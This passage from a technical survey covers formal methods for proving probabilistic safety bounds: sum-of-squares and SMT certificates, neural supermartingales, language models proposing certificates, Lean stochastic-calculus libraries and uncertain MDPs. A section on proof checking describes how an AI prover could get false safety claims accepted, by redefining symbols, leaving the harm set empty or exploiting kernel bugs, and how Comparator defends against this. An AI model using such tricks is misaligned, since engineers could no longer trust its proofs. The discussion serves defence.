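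Some conditions have to hold only in a region, such as $-1 \le x \le 1$. To prove $p(x) \ge 0$ there, the program searches for a sum of squares $s(x)$ such that $p(x) - s(x)(1 - x^2)$ is also a sum of squares. Inside the region, $s(x)(1 - x^2)$ is nonnegative, so $p(x)$ is too.

The solver's answer contains small numerical errors. If it returned 0.00022499 instead of 0.000225 in the example, the inequality would be false near $x^2 = 0.0075$. *Rational rounding* fixes this by replacing the decimals with exact fractions and checking the result in exact arithmetic. It needs some room for the rounding, so suppose the engineer raises the limit to 0.00023. With $z = (1, x^2)$, the matrix is

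$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.00023 & -0.03 \\ -0.03 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal entries of $Q$ are positive, and so is its determinant, $0.00092 - 0.0009 = 0.00002$. This proves exactly that $Q$ is positive semidefinite. With the original limit, the determinant is zero, and the slightest rounding error could make it negative.

Skipping the exact check is risky. Cao and colleagues rechecked seven certificates that SynNLF, a sum-of-squares tool, had accepted numerically, and could confirm only three.

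The method doesn't directly handle sines, exponentials or most neural networks. Some polynomials, such as $x^4y^2 + x^2y^4 - 3x^2y^2 + 1$, are never negative but still aren't sums of squares. The matrix $Q$ also grows quickly as variables are added. For a general polynomial of degree 8, it has 210 rows with six variables and 1,001 with ten.

### SMT solvers and "delta-sat"

An SMT solver can check that $GV \le c$ for every $x$ between −1 and 1 by searching for a counterexample, an $x$ in that range with $GV > c$. If the solver returns "unsat", no counterexample exists and the condition holds. If it returns "sat", it also provides a counterexample, which the learner can use. The solver may also run out of time.

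Z3, cvc5 and Yices give exact answers for polynomials. For formulas with sines, exponentials or smooth neural networks, many researchers use dReal, which repeatedly divides a bounded region and discards the pieces that provably contain no counterexample. If it discards every piece, it returns "unsat", which proves the exact condition. Otherwise it returns "delta-sat", which means only that a slightly weaker version of the formula has a solution.

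Suppose the tolerance is 0.001 and the claim is $x^2 \ge 0$. A counterexample would need $x^2 < 0$, which is impossible. But $x = 0$ satisfies the weaker condition $x^2 < 0.001$, so dReal can return "delta-sat". It can return the same answer for the false claim $x^2 \ge 0.0001$. A "delta-sat" answer therefore neither proves nor disproves a claim.

This often happens where a condition holds with equality, as stability conditions do at a system's resting point. Some tools therefore leave out a small disc around that point, so they prove nothing inside it. Cao and colleagues rechecked the full conditions for four certificates that neural tools had accepted, and got only "delta-sat" for them.

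For a finite-horizon probability bound, the engineer can allow the certificate to grow slightly faster. For $V = x^4$, $GV$ never exceeds 0.000225. If the engineer sets the limit on $GV$ at 0.0013, even the weaker question has no solution, so dReal must eventually return "unsat". This limit raises the bound on harm from 0.2% to 1.3%. With a smaller tolerance, the bound would rise less, but dReal might take much longer.

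### Bounds over whole regions

A verifier can also calculate limits on an expression over a whole region. For $k = 70$ in the loop example, the condition is

$$GV = (0.7 - 42x^2)\,e^{70x^2} \le 1 .$$

When $x$ is between 0 and 0.1, the first factor is at most 0.7 and the second at most 2.01, so $GV$ is at most 1.41. This bound is too loose to prove the condition because the two factors reach their highest values at different points. The true maximum is 0.71. Splitting the interval at 0.05 and 0.075 gives upper bounds of 0.83, 0.88 and 0.93. Between 0.1 and 0.13 the bound is 0.91, and from 0.13 to 1 the first factor is negative. Checking these five intervals therefore proves the condition for positive $x$, and symmetry covers negative $x$.

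The same method works for neural networks, one neuron at a time, and is then called *interval bound propagation*. Given a network and an input region, it returns lower and upper limits on the output. The limits become looser with each layer, because intervals don't record how the neurons depend on one another.

*Linear bound propagation* keeps part of that information. For $\tanh(x) - x/2$ with $x$ between 0 and 1, interval bounds put the first term between 0 and 0.77 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so they show only that the difference is at least −0.5. Linear bounds put $\tanh(x)$ between $0.76x$ and $x$ on this range, so the difference lies between $0.26x$ and $0.5x$ and is never negative.

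Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, extended this method to control barrier functions, whose inequality contains the network's derivatives. By the chain rule, these derivatives are products of terms from each layer. Products are not linear, but they have linear bounds. If $a \ge a_0$ and $b \ge b_0$, then $(a-a_0)(b-b_0) \ge 0$, and so

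$$ab \ge a_0 b + b_0 a - a_0 b_0 .$$

The program divides the state space into triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. In each piece, it tries to prove the inequality and then looks for a definite violation. If it can do neither, it cuts the piece in two across its longest edge.

Vertovec and colleagues tested the method on six systems with two to four variables and verified the whole state space each time. They used a desktop computer with an old consumer graphics card.

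| Neurons in each hidden layer | Regions examined | Time | dReal on the same network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 seconds | 635 seconds |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 seconds | 1,820 seconds |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 seconds | Timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 seconds | Timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 seconds | No result |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 36 minutes | No result |

The last network was no larger than the first but needed about 2,000 times as many regions, so network size is a poor guide to how hard the proof is. None of the systems has random noise, so these results don't include a probability bound. An SDE would also require bounds on the network's second derivatives.

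### Noise turns the next value into an integral

In discrete time, a supermartingale certificate limits the expected value of $V$ after the next step. With Gaussian noise, this expected value is an integral over infinitely many noise values.

For polynomials the integral has an exact formula. If $w$ is Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[(x+w)^4] = x^4 + 6\sigma^2x^2 + 3\sigma^4 .$$

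The result is another polynomial, so sums of squares still work. There is usually no such formula for a neural network. A verifier can instead divide the noise into ranges, multiply the highest value of $V$ in each range by the probability of that range, and add the results.

Suppose the state is 0, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and $V = x^2$, with $V = 1$ on the harm set. The exact expected value of $V$ after one step is 0.01. Splitting the noise into ranges of width 0.1 and counting anything beyond 0.3 as harm gives an upper bound of 0.024. Ranges half as wide, extending to 0.4, reduce it to 0.015. The overestimate is added to the bound on harm at every step, so an extra 0.014 per step adds 14 percentage points over ten steps.

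The integral can even be infinite. The function $e^{50x^2}$ gave an excellent bound in continuous time, but its expected value is infinite after one step of noise with standard deviation 0.1, because the function grows as fast as the Gaussian density falls. Capping $V$ at its level on the harm set fixes this, since higher values are not needed.

Each source of noise also multiplies the number of terms in the sum. If three noise variables are each divided into 20 ranges, the sum has 8,000 terms for every region of the state space. In continuous time, the generator replaces this integral with derivatives, but an integral is still needed if random jumps can land in many different places.

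### Neural certificates for noisy systems

Researchers used neural supermartingales in 2021 to prove that randomised programs terminate. In 2023 Đorđe Žikelić and colleagues published a version for reach-avoid claims in discrete time. Neustroev and colleagues then extended the approach to continuous time, using a similar proof.

The two test systems, the inverted pendulum and the system with proportional noise, each have two variables. For the pendulum, the certificate network had two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and the policy network had hidden layers of 64 neurons. The specification required a 90% probability of reaching the target without harm and a 90% probability of then staying there.

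For the 90% reach-avoid bound, $V$ must be at least ten times as high on the harm set as at the start. Training used a target ratio of 40 to leave a margin for loose interval bounds, and penalised large weights because they make the bounds looser. After every 1,000 training steps, the verifier divided the state space into 160,000 cells for the pendulum and 40,000 for the other system. It split any cell where it could not prove that $GV$ was negative, which happened often because the bounds on $GV$ are much looser than those on $V$. After a failed check, training continued on new random samples, without the counterexamples that a full propose-and-refute loop would use.

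On a laptop, each check took an average of 15 seconds for the pendulum and 21 seconds for the other system. Training needed an average of 3 checks for the pendulum and 11 for the other system before one succeeded.

The published guarantees need some repairs. The constant noise that rules out the pendulum's staying claim also affects its reach-avoid claim, because it can push the pendulum out of the box that the verifier checked. Requiring $V$ to be at least as high on the edges of the box as on the harm set would solve this. The published rule for selecting cells also skips those where $V$ may cross the harm level. The verifier should check these cells too, because $GV$ must be negative in the part of the cell below that level.

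### Language models that propose certificates

A language model can also be the learner. *BarrierBench*, which Taheri, Taban and colleagues published in 2025, presents 100 safety problems and a method that returns SMT counterexamples to a language model. For some problems with sines and cosines, the method used polynomial approximations. Replacing $\cos x$ with $1 - x^2/2$, for instance, turns $1 + \cos x$, which is never negative, into an expression that is negative when $|x| > 2$. A proof for the approximation covers the original system only if it also accounts for the approximation error.

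Cao and colleagues kept 32 of these problems for their own benchmark and removed most of the others because they were too simple or too similar. They added 48 systems from other publications, 11 extended versions of existing systems and 14 new ones, for a total of 105. Their program, LLM2Cert, prompts a language model for a certificate and, where needed, a policy. It tests the proposal on several thousand samples, then sends each remaining condition either to SMT solvers, with a 30-second limit, or to Lean, where the same language model writes the proof. It uses counterexamples and failed proofs to guide the next proposal, and makes at most five proposals.

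One of the problems has two variables and a cosine:

$$\dot x_1 = x_2 + u_1, \qquad \dot x_2 = -0.3x_1 - 0.2(1+\cos x_1)\,x_2 - 0.1x_1^3 + u_2 .$$

The system starts within 0.6 of the origin, and harm means coming within 1 of the point (2, 2). The controls $u_1$ and $u_2$ must stay between −1 and 1. The language model proposed the controls $u_i = -x_i/(1+x_i^2)$ and the function $B = 1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2$, which is positive inside the circle of radius 1 around the origin. The system starts inside this circle, and the harmful region lies outside it. If $B$ is increasing whenever the system is on the circle, the system can never leave.

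SMT solvers quickly confirmed the limits on the controls and the positions of the initial and harm sets. The remaining condition, that $B$ increases on the circle, contains the cosine. Z3 and Yices do not support cosines, dReal needs limits on the variables, which the problem did not state, and cvc5 ran out of time. LLM2Cert therefore sent the condition to Lean. On the circle, the rate of change of $B$ is

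$$2\left(\frac{x_1^2}{1+x_1^2}+\frac{x_2^2}{1+x_2^2}\right)-\frac{7-x_1^2}{5}\,x_1x_2+0.4\,(1+\cos x_1)\,x_2^2 .$$

Neither $x_1^2$ nor $x_2^2$ exceeds 1 there, so the first term is at least $x_1^2 + x_2^2 = 1$. The second term is at least −0.7 because $x_1x_2$ is never above 0.5. The last term is never negative, so the total is at least 0.3. The language model's first two Lean proofs failed because of a wrong theorem name and a syntax error, but Lean accepted the third.

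A person might have avoided Lean here by adding the constraint that both variables lie between −1 and 1, which holds everywhere on the circle. With it, dReal would probably have proved the condition, because the margin of 0.3 is far larger than dReal's tolerance.

Three reduced versions of LLM2Cert verified fewer of the 105 problems than the full program:

| Version | Problems verified |
|---|---|
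| Full program | 81 |
| First proposal only, without feedback | 63 |
| Lean only | 60 |
| SMT solvers only | 57 |

The full program was 17.1 percentage points better than a single proposal. It verified 66 of the 80 problems from the literature but only 8 of the 14 new ones, which have five to ten variables. In a separate test on 26 failed Lean proofs, the model repaired 21 when given organised error messages and suggestions from the library, but only one when told just that the proof had failed.

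Cao and colleagues also tested how many of the 81 successful certificates each method could confirm by itself. SMT solvers confirmed all 41 for polynomial systems and 18 of the other 40, leaving 22 unresolved. Raising the time limit from 30 seconds to 15 minutes per condition added only one certificate. Lean alone confirmed 64 but took almost ten minutes on average, compared with about four seconds for SMT. The test favours the combined program because it includes only certificates that the combined program had already verified.

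SMT solvers settled 253 of the 296 conditions, and LLM2Cert accepts their "unsat" answers without a proof that Lean's kernel could check. Anyone who relies on those results must therefore trust the solvers as well as Lean.

### From certain safety to a probability bound

LLM2Cert has not yet produced a probability bound, because its problem setting has no random noise. In some problems a constant may take any value in a range, and the certificate must work for all these values, but the model assigns them no probabilities. Cao and colleagues leave random systems for future work.

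Adding noise to the cosine example shows what would change. Suppose each variable has independent noise of strength 0.1. It is no longer enough for $B$ to increase on the circle, because noise can carry the system across. The certificate now needs a limit on its expected growth everywhere inside. Let $r$ be the distance from the origin and take $V = e^{10r^2}$. The estimates from the Lean proof also work inside the circle, where they show that the drift lowers $r^2$ at a rate of at least $0.3r^2$. Including the noise gives

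$$GV \le (0.2 - r^2)\,e^{10r^2} \le 0.28 .$$

At the start, $V$ is at most $e^{3.6}$, or about 37, and on the circle it is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The probability of leaving the circle within 10 time units is therefore at most

$$\frac{37 + 0.28 \times 10}{22{,}000} \approx 0.0018 .$$

A language model could propose this function, and Lean could check the inequality for $GV$ much as it checked the one for $B$. Proving the probability bound in Lean would also require a formal proof of the theorem about stochastic differential equations that derives the bound from the inequality.

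## What a proof assistant must contain to check bounds in continuous time

A formal proof that a policy keeps the probability of harm below a threshold combines a general theorem, such as the barrier bound, with a check that a particular function $V$ meets the theorem's conditions. The theorem is proved once, but the check must be repeated for each system.

The two layers need very different mathematics. The general theorem contains all the probability theory. For the process $dX = -X\,dt + 0.1\,dW$ and $V = x^4$, the system check only requires writing $0.000225 - GV$ as a square, which is ordinary algebra that proof assistants handle easily.

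### The probability theory behind the general theorem

The safety claim is about whole paths, so the library first needs a probability measure on the set of all paths. Kolmogorov's extension theorem builds one from the joint distributions of the process at finitely many times, but those distributions don't determine whether harm occurs. Suppose a process equals 1 at a single moment, chosen uniformly at random from the next 10 seconds, and 0 at all other times. At any time fixed in advance it is 0 with probability 1, so its joint distributions are the same as those of a process that is always 0, even though it is certain to reach 1. Continuous paths rule out such spikes. The Kolmogorov–Chentsov theorem gives a continuous version of any process that moves little enough, on average, over short times.

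The library also needs *stochastic integrals*. A Brownian path is too jagged for ordinary calculus to define $\int \varphi\,dW$. Kiyosi Itô began with integrands that change only at finitely many times, for which the integral is a sum of terms $\xi_k\,(W_{t_{k+1}} - W_{t_k})$, where $\xi_k$ depends only on what has happened by time $t_k$. He extended this to other integrands by taking limits, which works because

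$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\Bigl(\int_0^T \varphi\,dW\Bigr)^2\Bigr] = \mathbb{E}\int_0^T \varphi_s^2\,ds,$$

so integrands that are close together have integrals that are close together. With this integral, an SDE has a precise meaning, and another theorem must show that it has exactly one solution.

*Itô's formula* then describes how $V$ changes along the solution. For $V = x^2$ and the process above, it gives

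$$X_t^2 = x_0^2 + \int_0^t (-2X_s^2 + 0.01)\,ds + \int_0^t 0.2\,X_s\,dW_s .$$

The first integral contains $GV$. As long as $X$ stays in a bounded region, the second is a *martingale*, meaning that its expected future value equals its present value.

The proof of the barrier bound stops the process when it enters the harm set. The library must therefore contain *stopping times*, which are random times that an observer can recognise without seeing the future. It must also contain a theorem that the martingale still averages zero when the process stops. Taking expected values then gives Dynkin's formula, and the barrier bound follows in two lines.

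### What the libraries contain

Isabelle has long had much of the theory for discrete time. *Certified Qualitative Analysis of the SIR ODE and Reusable Scalar Lemmas* (2026) cites Johannes Hölzl's formalisation of Markov chains in Isabelle. Researchers have also verified MDP algorithms there, including the checker for finite-model certificates. Isabelle also has a library of martingales in discrete and continuous time. For the motion of a hybrid system without noise, it has the theorem that well-behaved ordinary differential equations have unique solutions. *Formal verification of tilt estimation using the Rocq prover* (2026) adds this theorem to Rocq. Lean's Mathlib contains discrete-time martingales and their main theorems, so a discrete-time barrier bound needs little new theory.

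Continuous-time processes took longer to formalize. Degenne, Ledvinka and colleagues (2025), in *Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean*, constructed Brownian motion with continuous paths, using the Kolmogorov extension theorem and the Kolmogorov–Chentsov continuity theorem. They left for later the proofs that it is a martingale and that it starts afresh at every stopping time.

*A Machine-Checked Itô Calculus for Brownian Motion* (Coelho, 2026) added the Itô integral and Itô's formula in June, in about 7,900 lines of Lean. The formula covered only functions whose first three derivatives are bounded. This excludes $x^2$, whose derivative $2x$ is unbounded, as well as $x^4$ and $e^{50x^2}$. It also covered only functions of Brownian motion itself, not of a process with drift.

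*A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* (Coelho, 2026) reports that these limits were gone by November. The library's proof of Itô's formula now covers every function with a continuous second derivative, along any one-dimensional process $dX = b\,dt + \sigma\,dW$ whose coefficients are continuous in time and depend only on the past. All three certificates above meet these conditions.

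Coelho does not list the barrier bound among the results, but most of the pieces seem to be available for $dX = -X\,dt + 0.1\,dW$. Even the existence of a solution is easy in this case, because the noise has constant strength. Subtracting it leaves $Y = X - 0.1W$, which satisfies

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = -Y - 0.1\,W .$$

For each path of $W$, this is an ordinary differential equation.

### What is missing as of December 2026

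When the strength of the noise depends on the state, this subtraction no longer works. Coelho proves that an SDE has exactly one solution over any horizon if its drift and noise are Lipschitz everywhere. But over long horizons, the solution is only an *$L^2$ class*, a family of processes that agree with one another at almost all times. A process that is 0 except for a spike at one random instant belongs to the same class as the process that is always 0, so it makes no sense to ask whether a class ever reaches the harm set.

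The library constructs a process only when the time horizon $T$ satisfies $T L_b + \sqrt{T}\,L_\sigma < 1$, where $L_b$ and $L_\sigma$ bound how fast the drift and the noise strength change with the state. For example, with $L_b = 1$ and $L_\sigma = 0.5$, $T$ must be below about 0.6. Textbooks cover longer horizons by joining short solutions end to end, which should be routine to formalise.

Support for systems with several variables is a larger gap, because the library still assumes the general two-variable Itô formula without proof. It contains a product rule for two processes driven by the same Brownian motion, and applying this rule repeatedly gives Itô's formula for any polynomial. That would be enough for a polynomial certificate for a pendulum with noise only on its angular velocity, but not for a neural certificate or for the cosine example with independent noise on each variable.

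Jumps are the least developed part. Coelho defines a jump process by a list of properties and proves theorems about any process that has them, but the only such process the library constructs has no jumps. The list also requires independent increments, so what happens next cannot depend on the present state. The temperature of a heated room violates this, since a warm room loses heat faster than a cool one. Stochastic hybrid systems need jump rates that depend on the state, different dynamics in each mode, and forced jumps. Nobody appears to have published a construction of such processes in any proof assistant.

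### How fast gaps close, and what people assume meanwhile

These gaps may close soon. In 2025 one researcher wrote that it was not yet possible to formalise any non-trivial result about solutions of partial differential equations. *Formalization of De Giorgi--Nash--Moser Theory in Lean* (2026) quotes this remark and presents a large theory of such results, formalised by April 2026. Language models did much of the formalisation under close supervision, following detailed plans written by mathematicians.

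People can also assume a missing theorem instead of waiting for someone to formalise its proof. *An iterated-logarithm price of anytime validity for log-optimal e-processes* (Corenflos, 2026) is about *e-processes*, which are nonnegative random quantities whose expected value is at most 1 at every stopping time if a given statistical model is correct. A large value is therefore evidence against the model. Corenflos had Claude formalise every lemma, proposition and theorem in the paper from the written proofs. The formalisation assumes five theorems from the literature, including the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far a random walk strays, and a theorem on optimal stopping. Lean therefore confirms that the paper's results follow from these five theorems.

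The formalisation also improved the paper. While stating one claim in Lean, Corenflos noticed that the cited proposition proved only half of the claim, and then extended the proposition. A different proof, found for the formalisation, extended another result from finite sample spaces to all sample spaces.

A safety engineer could take the same approach now by assuming the Itô formula for several variables and proving the barrier bound from it. The assumption appears in the theorem's statement, so readers can compare it with a textbook. But the engineer must state it exactly. Suppose the assumed formula covers all continuous functions, including those with corners, and treats the second derivative as 0 at a corner. If the engineer applies it to $|W_t|$, where $W_t$ is Brownian motion started at 0, it implies that the average of $|W_t|$ is zero, which is false for $t > 0$. The engineer could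 use this contradiction to prove any bound, including that the probability of harm is zero.

### Three ways to run the system check

The most trustworthy way to check a system's inequalities is inside the kernel. This is practical for a sum of squares with a few dozen coefficients, but it may not be for a neural certificate. The unverified check of the neural pendulum certificate took 15 seconds, and it would take over four hours in the kernel if the kernel were 1,000 times slower than ordinary compiled code.

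Another way is to write a checking program in the proof assistant, prove that it accepts only true inequalities, and compile and run it. The program runs about as fast as ordinary software, but the compiler and the *runtime* (the supporting code that manages memory and files) must also be correct.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* tests what this means in practice. The author had an AI agent attack lean-zip, a compression program written and verified in Lean, with 105 million automatically generated inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find one in Lean's runtime, where a request for a block of nearly $2^{64}$ bytes overflowed the size calculation, so the runtime reserved only about 23 bytes. It also found that a damaged file could crash the program through its archive reader, which nobody had verified. The Lean Language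 Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026) records the repair of the runtime. A certificate checker has similar weak points, since it must read a file that an untrusted program produced.

The last way is to let an unverified solver search for an answer and record evidence for it, then have a small verified checker test that evidence. Lean's `bv_decide` command proves statements about fixed-length binary numbers this way. An outside solver produces a proof log, and verified code in Lean checks it. This saves the most time when the evidence is much harder to find than to check, as with sums of squares. For a neural network bounded on a million boxes, a log can record how the solver split the space, but the checker still has to recalculate the bound on each box.

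| Method | Speed | What must be correct, besides the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Proof inside the kernel | Slowest | The kernel |
| Verified program | Near that of ordinary software | The kernel, compiler, runtime and unverified input code |
| Unverified solver with a checked log | Full speed for the search, plus the time to check the log | Whatever the log checker relies on |
| Unverified solver without a checked log | Full speed | The whole solver |

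An engineer can combine these methods, for example by proving the general theorem in the kernel and checking the boxes with a verified program.

### Extra axioms and altered statements

A kernel accepts any proof that follows from the axioms in the file, including axioms that the prover has added. An unfinished proof in Lean contains `sorry`, which Lean treats as an axiom. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore recommends listing the axioms behind each theorem and accepting only Lean's three standard ones. Coelho's library runs this check automatically on 1,111 definitions and theorems whenever anyone rebuilds it. The check matters because the Brownian motion package still contains unfinished proofs, although none of the checked results depends on them.

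Checking which axioms a proof uses doesn't detect redefined symbols. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, redefines addition of natural numbers as multiplication and then "proves" that $1 + 0 = 0$. The proof passes the build, the axiom check and a tool that replays stored proofs through the kernel, and Lean displays the theorem as `1 + 0 = 0`. An AI prover could redefine "less than or equal to" in a safety claim in the same way.

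Lean's *Comparator* guards against this. An engineer writes the statement in a trusted file, leaving out the proof, and the prover submits a separate file with the proof. Comparator builds the submission in a sandbox, so that malicious code cannot alter the trusted file. It then checks three things:

- Every definition used in the statement is the same in both files.
- The proof uses only permitted axioms.
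- The kernel accepts the proof.

Rute's trick fails because the two files define addition differently. The trusted file can also leave a definition blank for the prover to fill in. This could be useful for the policy, since the prover would have to supply a policy and prove it safe, though it might choose one that never moves the robot. Leaving the harm set blank would be a mistake, because the prover could make it empty.

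Comparator cannot check a proof that uses native evaluation, because it has no access to Lean's compiler. An engineer who needs compiled code to check millions of boxes could still use Comparator to check the general theorem and the proof that the box-checking program is correct, but would have to trust the program's run separately.

The kernel can also be wrong. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes a fix for an error, found in July 2026, that let a malicious program get any statement accepted as proved, even through Comparator. Comparator can also require agreement from nanoda, an independent kernel that didn't have this error. But the person who found the error showed that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated error in nanoda. Exploiting such errors takes deliberate effort, so an honest engineer is unlikely to do it, but an AI prover trained to get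 proofs accepted might learn to exploit them. The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones.

### Statements about no real system

A theorem can also pass all these checks and apply to nothing. An earlier version of Coelho's library proved that the option prices from a model with $n$ time steps converge to those of a continuous model, provided that no step count $n$, including $n = 0$, allows risk-free profit. Lean defines division by zero as 0, so the step length $T/0$ was 0, and no market could meet the condition. Someone found the mistake by reading the statement.

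The same thing could easily happen in a safety proof. The cosine example has the term $-0.1x_1^3$ in its drift, which is not Lipschitz over the whole plane. If an engineer assumes that it is, to use the theorem on solutions, Lean will accept any bound. The engineer can validly change the drift far outside the circle, where the process has already stopped, to make it Lipschitz.

To catch such mistakes, Coelho pairs one of the library's main theorems with a proof that some object satisfies its assumptions. An engineer can also try to prove the safety claim for an obviously dangerous policy. If the proof succeeds, the harm set may be empty or the assumptions may be contradictory.

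### The model in the proof and the system in use

Even a correct theorem may describe a different controller from the one in the robot. Somebody may retrain the network after the proof, or an error in the export program may swap degrees and radians. Coelho's library stores a *hash*, a short fingerprint, of the inputs to every verified result, and marks the result as out of date if any input changes. A robot's software could similarly block network weights whose hash differs from the one in the proof. This check would detect a retrained network, but not a mistake in translating the weights into the proof assistant.

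The proof usually treats the network as a function on real numbers, but the robot calculates with floating-point numbers, so rounding also makes the two controllers differ. The certificate can allow for this rounding error. Suppose a controller supplies the drift $-x$ in the process above, and rounding changes it by at most 0.001. For $V = x^4$, this adds at most $0.004\,|x|^3$ to $GV$, so the maximum of $GV$ rises from 0.000225 to about 0.000228. The bound on harm over 10 time units rises from 0.225% to about 0.228%.

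## When the model's own probabilities are uncertain

A certificate can also allow for errors in the world model's probabilities. In the docking robot's model, a repair causes harm with probability 0.05, and a robot that always repairs has a 0.53% chance of harm from the normal state. If the true probability is 0.06, and the chance that a repair gets the robot to the dock is 0.44 instead of 0.45, the risk from the normal state rises to 0.63%. The table that certified the 0.6% limit then fails, because the expected value after one step from "degraded" is 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.006 = 0.063, above the 0.06 in the table. The robot meets the limit only if the probability that a repair causes harm is at most 0.057.

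### Interval models

The ranges of transition probabilities in an interval MDP can also represent what the engineer doesn't know, rather than differences between the points in a cell. The bound again assumes the worst probabilities that the ranges allow, so the Bellman equations for the lowest guaranteed risk of harm become

$$x_s = \min_a \max_{P} \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,x_{s'} ,$$

where the maximum is over all the allowed probabilities. *Robust value iteration* solves these equations by repeated substitution, and *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) notes that PRISM and Storm both offer it. If a repair causes harm with probability 0.04 to 0.06, and the robot becomes degraded with probability 0.09 to 0.11, the worst-case risk from the normal state is 0.70%.

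Whether a probability range includes zero matters for requirements over infinite runs. If a robot's chance of finding its charger on any attempt is between 0.0001 and 0.01, it will eventually recharge if it keeps trying, but if the range starts at 0, the robot may never recharge. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) extends the automaton method to interval MDPs, including those learned from data, and finds that the structure of the intervals makes a sharp difference.

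### Learning the intervals from data

An engineer can estimate how often repairs cause harm by counting. A method produces 95% confidence intervals if, whatever the true rate is, the interval has at least a 95% chance of containing it. For a rate of about 5%, the usual textbook formula gives

$$\frac{1.96^2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}{0.01^2} \approx 1{,}800$$

as the number of repairs needed to know the rate to within one percentage point.

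That formula is only an approximation. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) lists the textbook interval among those that miss the true value more often than they should. If an engineer watches 50 repairs and none causes harm, the textbook interval runs from 0 to 0. When the true rate is 5%, this outcome alone makes the interval miss 7.7% of the time, more than the 5% that 95% confidence allows.

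Budde and colleagues recommend the *Clopper–Pearson interval*, which uses the exact distribution of the number of harmful repairs. If 5% of the observed repairs cause harm, the interval's upper limit falls to 6% after about 2,200 repairs. The *Okamoto bound* is simpler and also sound, but it takes about 18,400 repairs to reach the same limit because it allows for rates near 50%, which are harder to estimate.

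The robot needs an upper limit of 5.7%, not 6%. If the engineer doesn't also need a lower limit, about 3,100 repairs are enough to establish this with 95% confidence when 5% of them cause harm. About 155 of those repairs would be harmful, so the engineer would have to collect the data somewhere they wouldn't hurt people, such as a test hall with dummies, and then argue that the results apply to a care home.

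The engineer must also choose the number of repairs in advance. Budde and colleagues warn against recalculating the interval after every observation and stopping once it is narrow enough. Stopping as soon as the upper limit falls below 5.7% is also unsound, because it gives an unsafe robot thousands of chances to pass by luck.

A whole model has many unknown probabilities, each with its own interval. To be 95% confident that 1,000 intervals are all correct, an engineer can compute each one with 99.995% confidence, so that the chances of error add up to at most 5%. If nobody has tried an action in some state, the intervals for that action's outcomes run from 0 to 1.

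### Probability and confidence

The finished claim is that, with 95% confidence, the probability of harm is at most 0.6%. The 0.6% is a limit on the risk during a trip, while the 95% describes how reliable the data collection was. If the data happened to be misleading, the risk may exceed 0.6% on every trip by every robot in the fleet, and the proof doesn't limit by how much.

For a single trip, the probabilities of the two kinds of failure can be added. The engineer's data are misleading with probability at most 5%, and otherwise harm occurs with probability at most 0.6%, so the total is at most 5.6%. An operator who wants a total below 1% needs more than 99.6% confidence.

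Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra observations. For an interval of $\pm w$ around the estimate with confidence $1-\delta$, the Okamoto bound requires $\ln(2/\delta)/(2w^2)$ observations. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence roughly doubles that number, whereas halving $w$ quadruples it.

### Unknowns that affect several probabilities

Giving each probability its own interval can make a bound much too pessimistic, because all the probabilities can then take their worst values at once. Suppose a drone flies out and back in a steady wind of unknown direction. It crashes with probability $\theta$ on the way out and $0.02 - \theta$ on the way back, where $\theta$ is somewhere between 0 and 0.02. The total risk is at most 2% for every $\theta$. An interval model allows a 2% risk on each leg, so its bound is almost 4%.

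A *parametric MDP* avoids this by writing the probabilities as formulas that share the same unknowns. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, use the example of a Mars rover that receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, a command gets through with probability $v_1\theta_1 + v_2\theta_2$, where the weights $v_1$ and $v_2$ are known and the reliabilities $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are not. If the data from one position give an interval from $l$ to $u$, then

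$$l \le v_1\theta_1 + v_2\theta_2 \le u .$$

The reliabilities that satisfy all these constraints form a region, which contains the true values with the chosen confidence. The region also limits the probabilities at positions the rover has never visited.

Finding the best policy for the worst case over this region is NP-hard in general, because the same reliabilities must apply everywhere. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore use the region to calculate a narrower interval for each formula, then solve the resulting interval MDP. This loses some precision, but the intervals still cover the true model.

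A test of the method on a rover model with 191,868 states used 100,000 sampled runs and 99.9% confidence. From the same data, separate intervals placed a policy's probability of success between 0 and 0.797, while the narrower intervals placed it between 0.488 and 0.515. The calculation took 115 seconds with the narrower intervals and 92 seconds with the separate ones.

Sometimes no values of the unknowns satisfy all the constraints. If the formulas are right, this happens at most 0.1% of the time at 99.9% confidence, so it is strong evidence that the formulas are wrong. Separate intervals can't reveal this kind of error.

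### Certificates that contain the unknowns

A certificate's values can also be formulas in an uncertain probability. Let $h$ be the probability that a repair harms someone. Suppose the docking robot's table has the values $0.11h$ for "normal", $1.1h$ for "degraded", 1 for "harm" and 0 for "docked". The expected values after one step are $0.1 \times 1.1h = 0.11h$ from "normal" and $h + 0.5 \times 0.11h = 1.055h$ from "degraded". Neither exceeds the value of the state it starts from, so the table passes for any $h$. Starting from "normal", it proves a bound of 0.55% if repairs cause harm 5% of the time and 0.66% if they do so 6% of the time.

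In September 2026, Mallik and Žikelić extended this idea to models with continuous states. They treat each unknown parameter as an extra state variable that never changes. This turns the parametric model into an ordinary one, so the existing rules for supermartingale certificates apply to a function $V(x,u)$ of the state $x$ and the parameters $u$. Their program uses an SMT solver to search for a polynomial $V$. If it can't reach an answer for a range of parameter values, it splits the range in two and tries each half.

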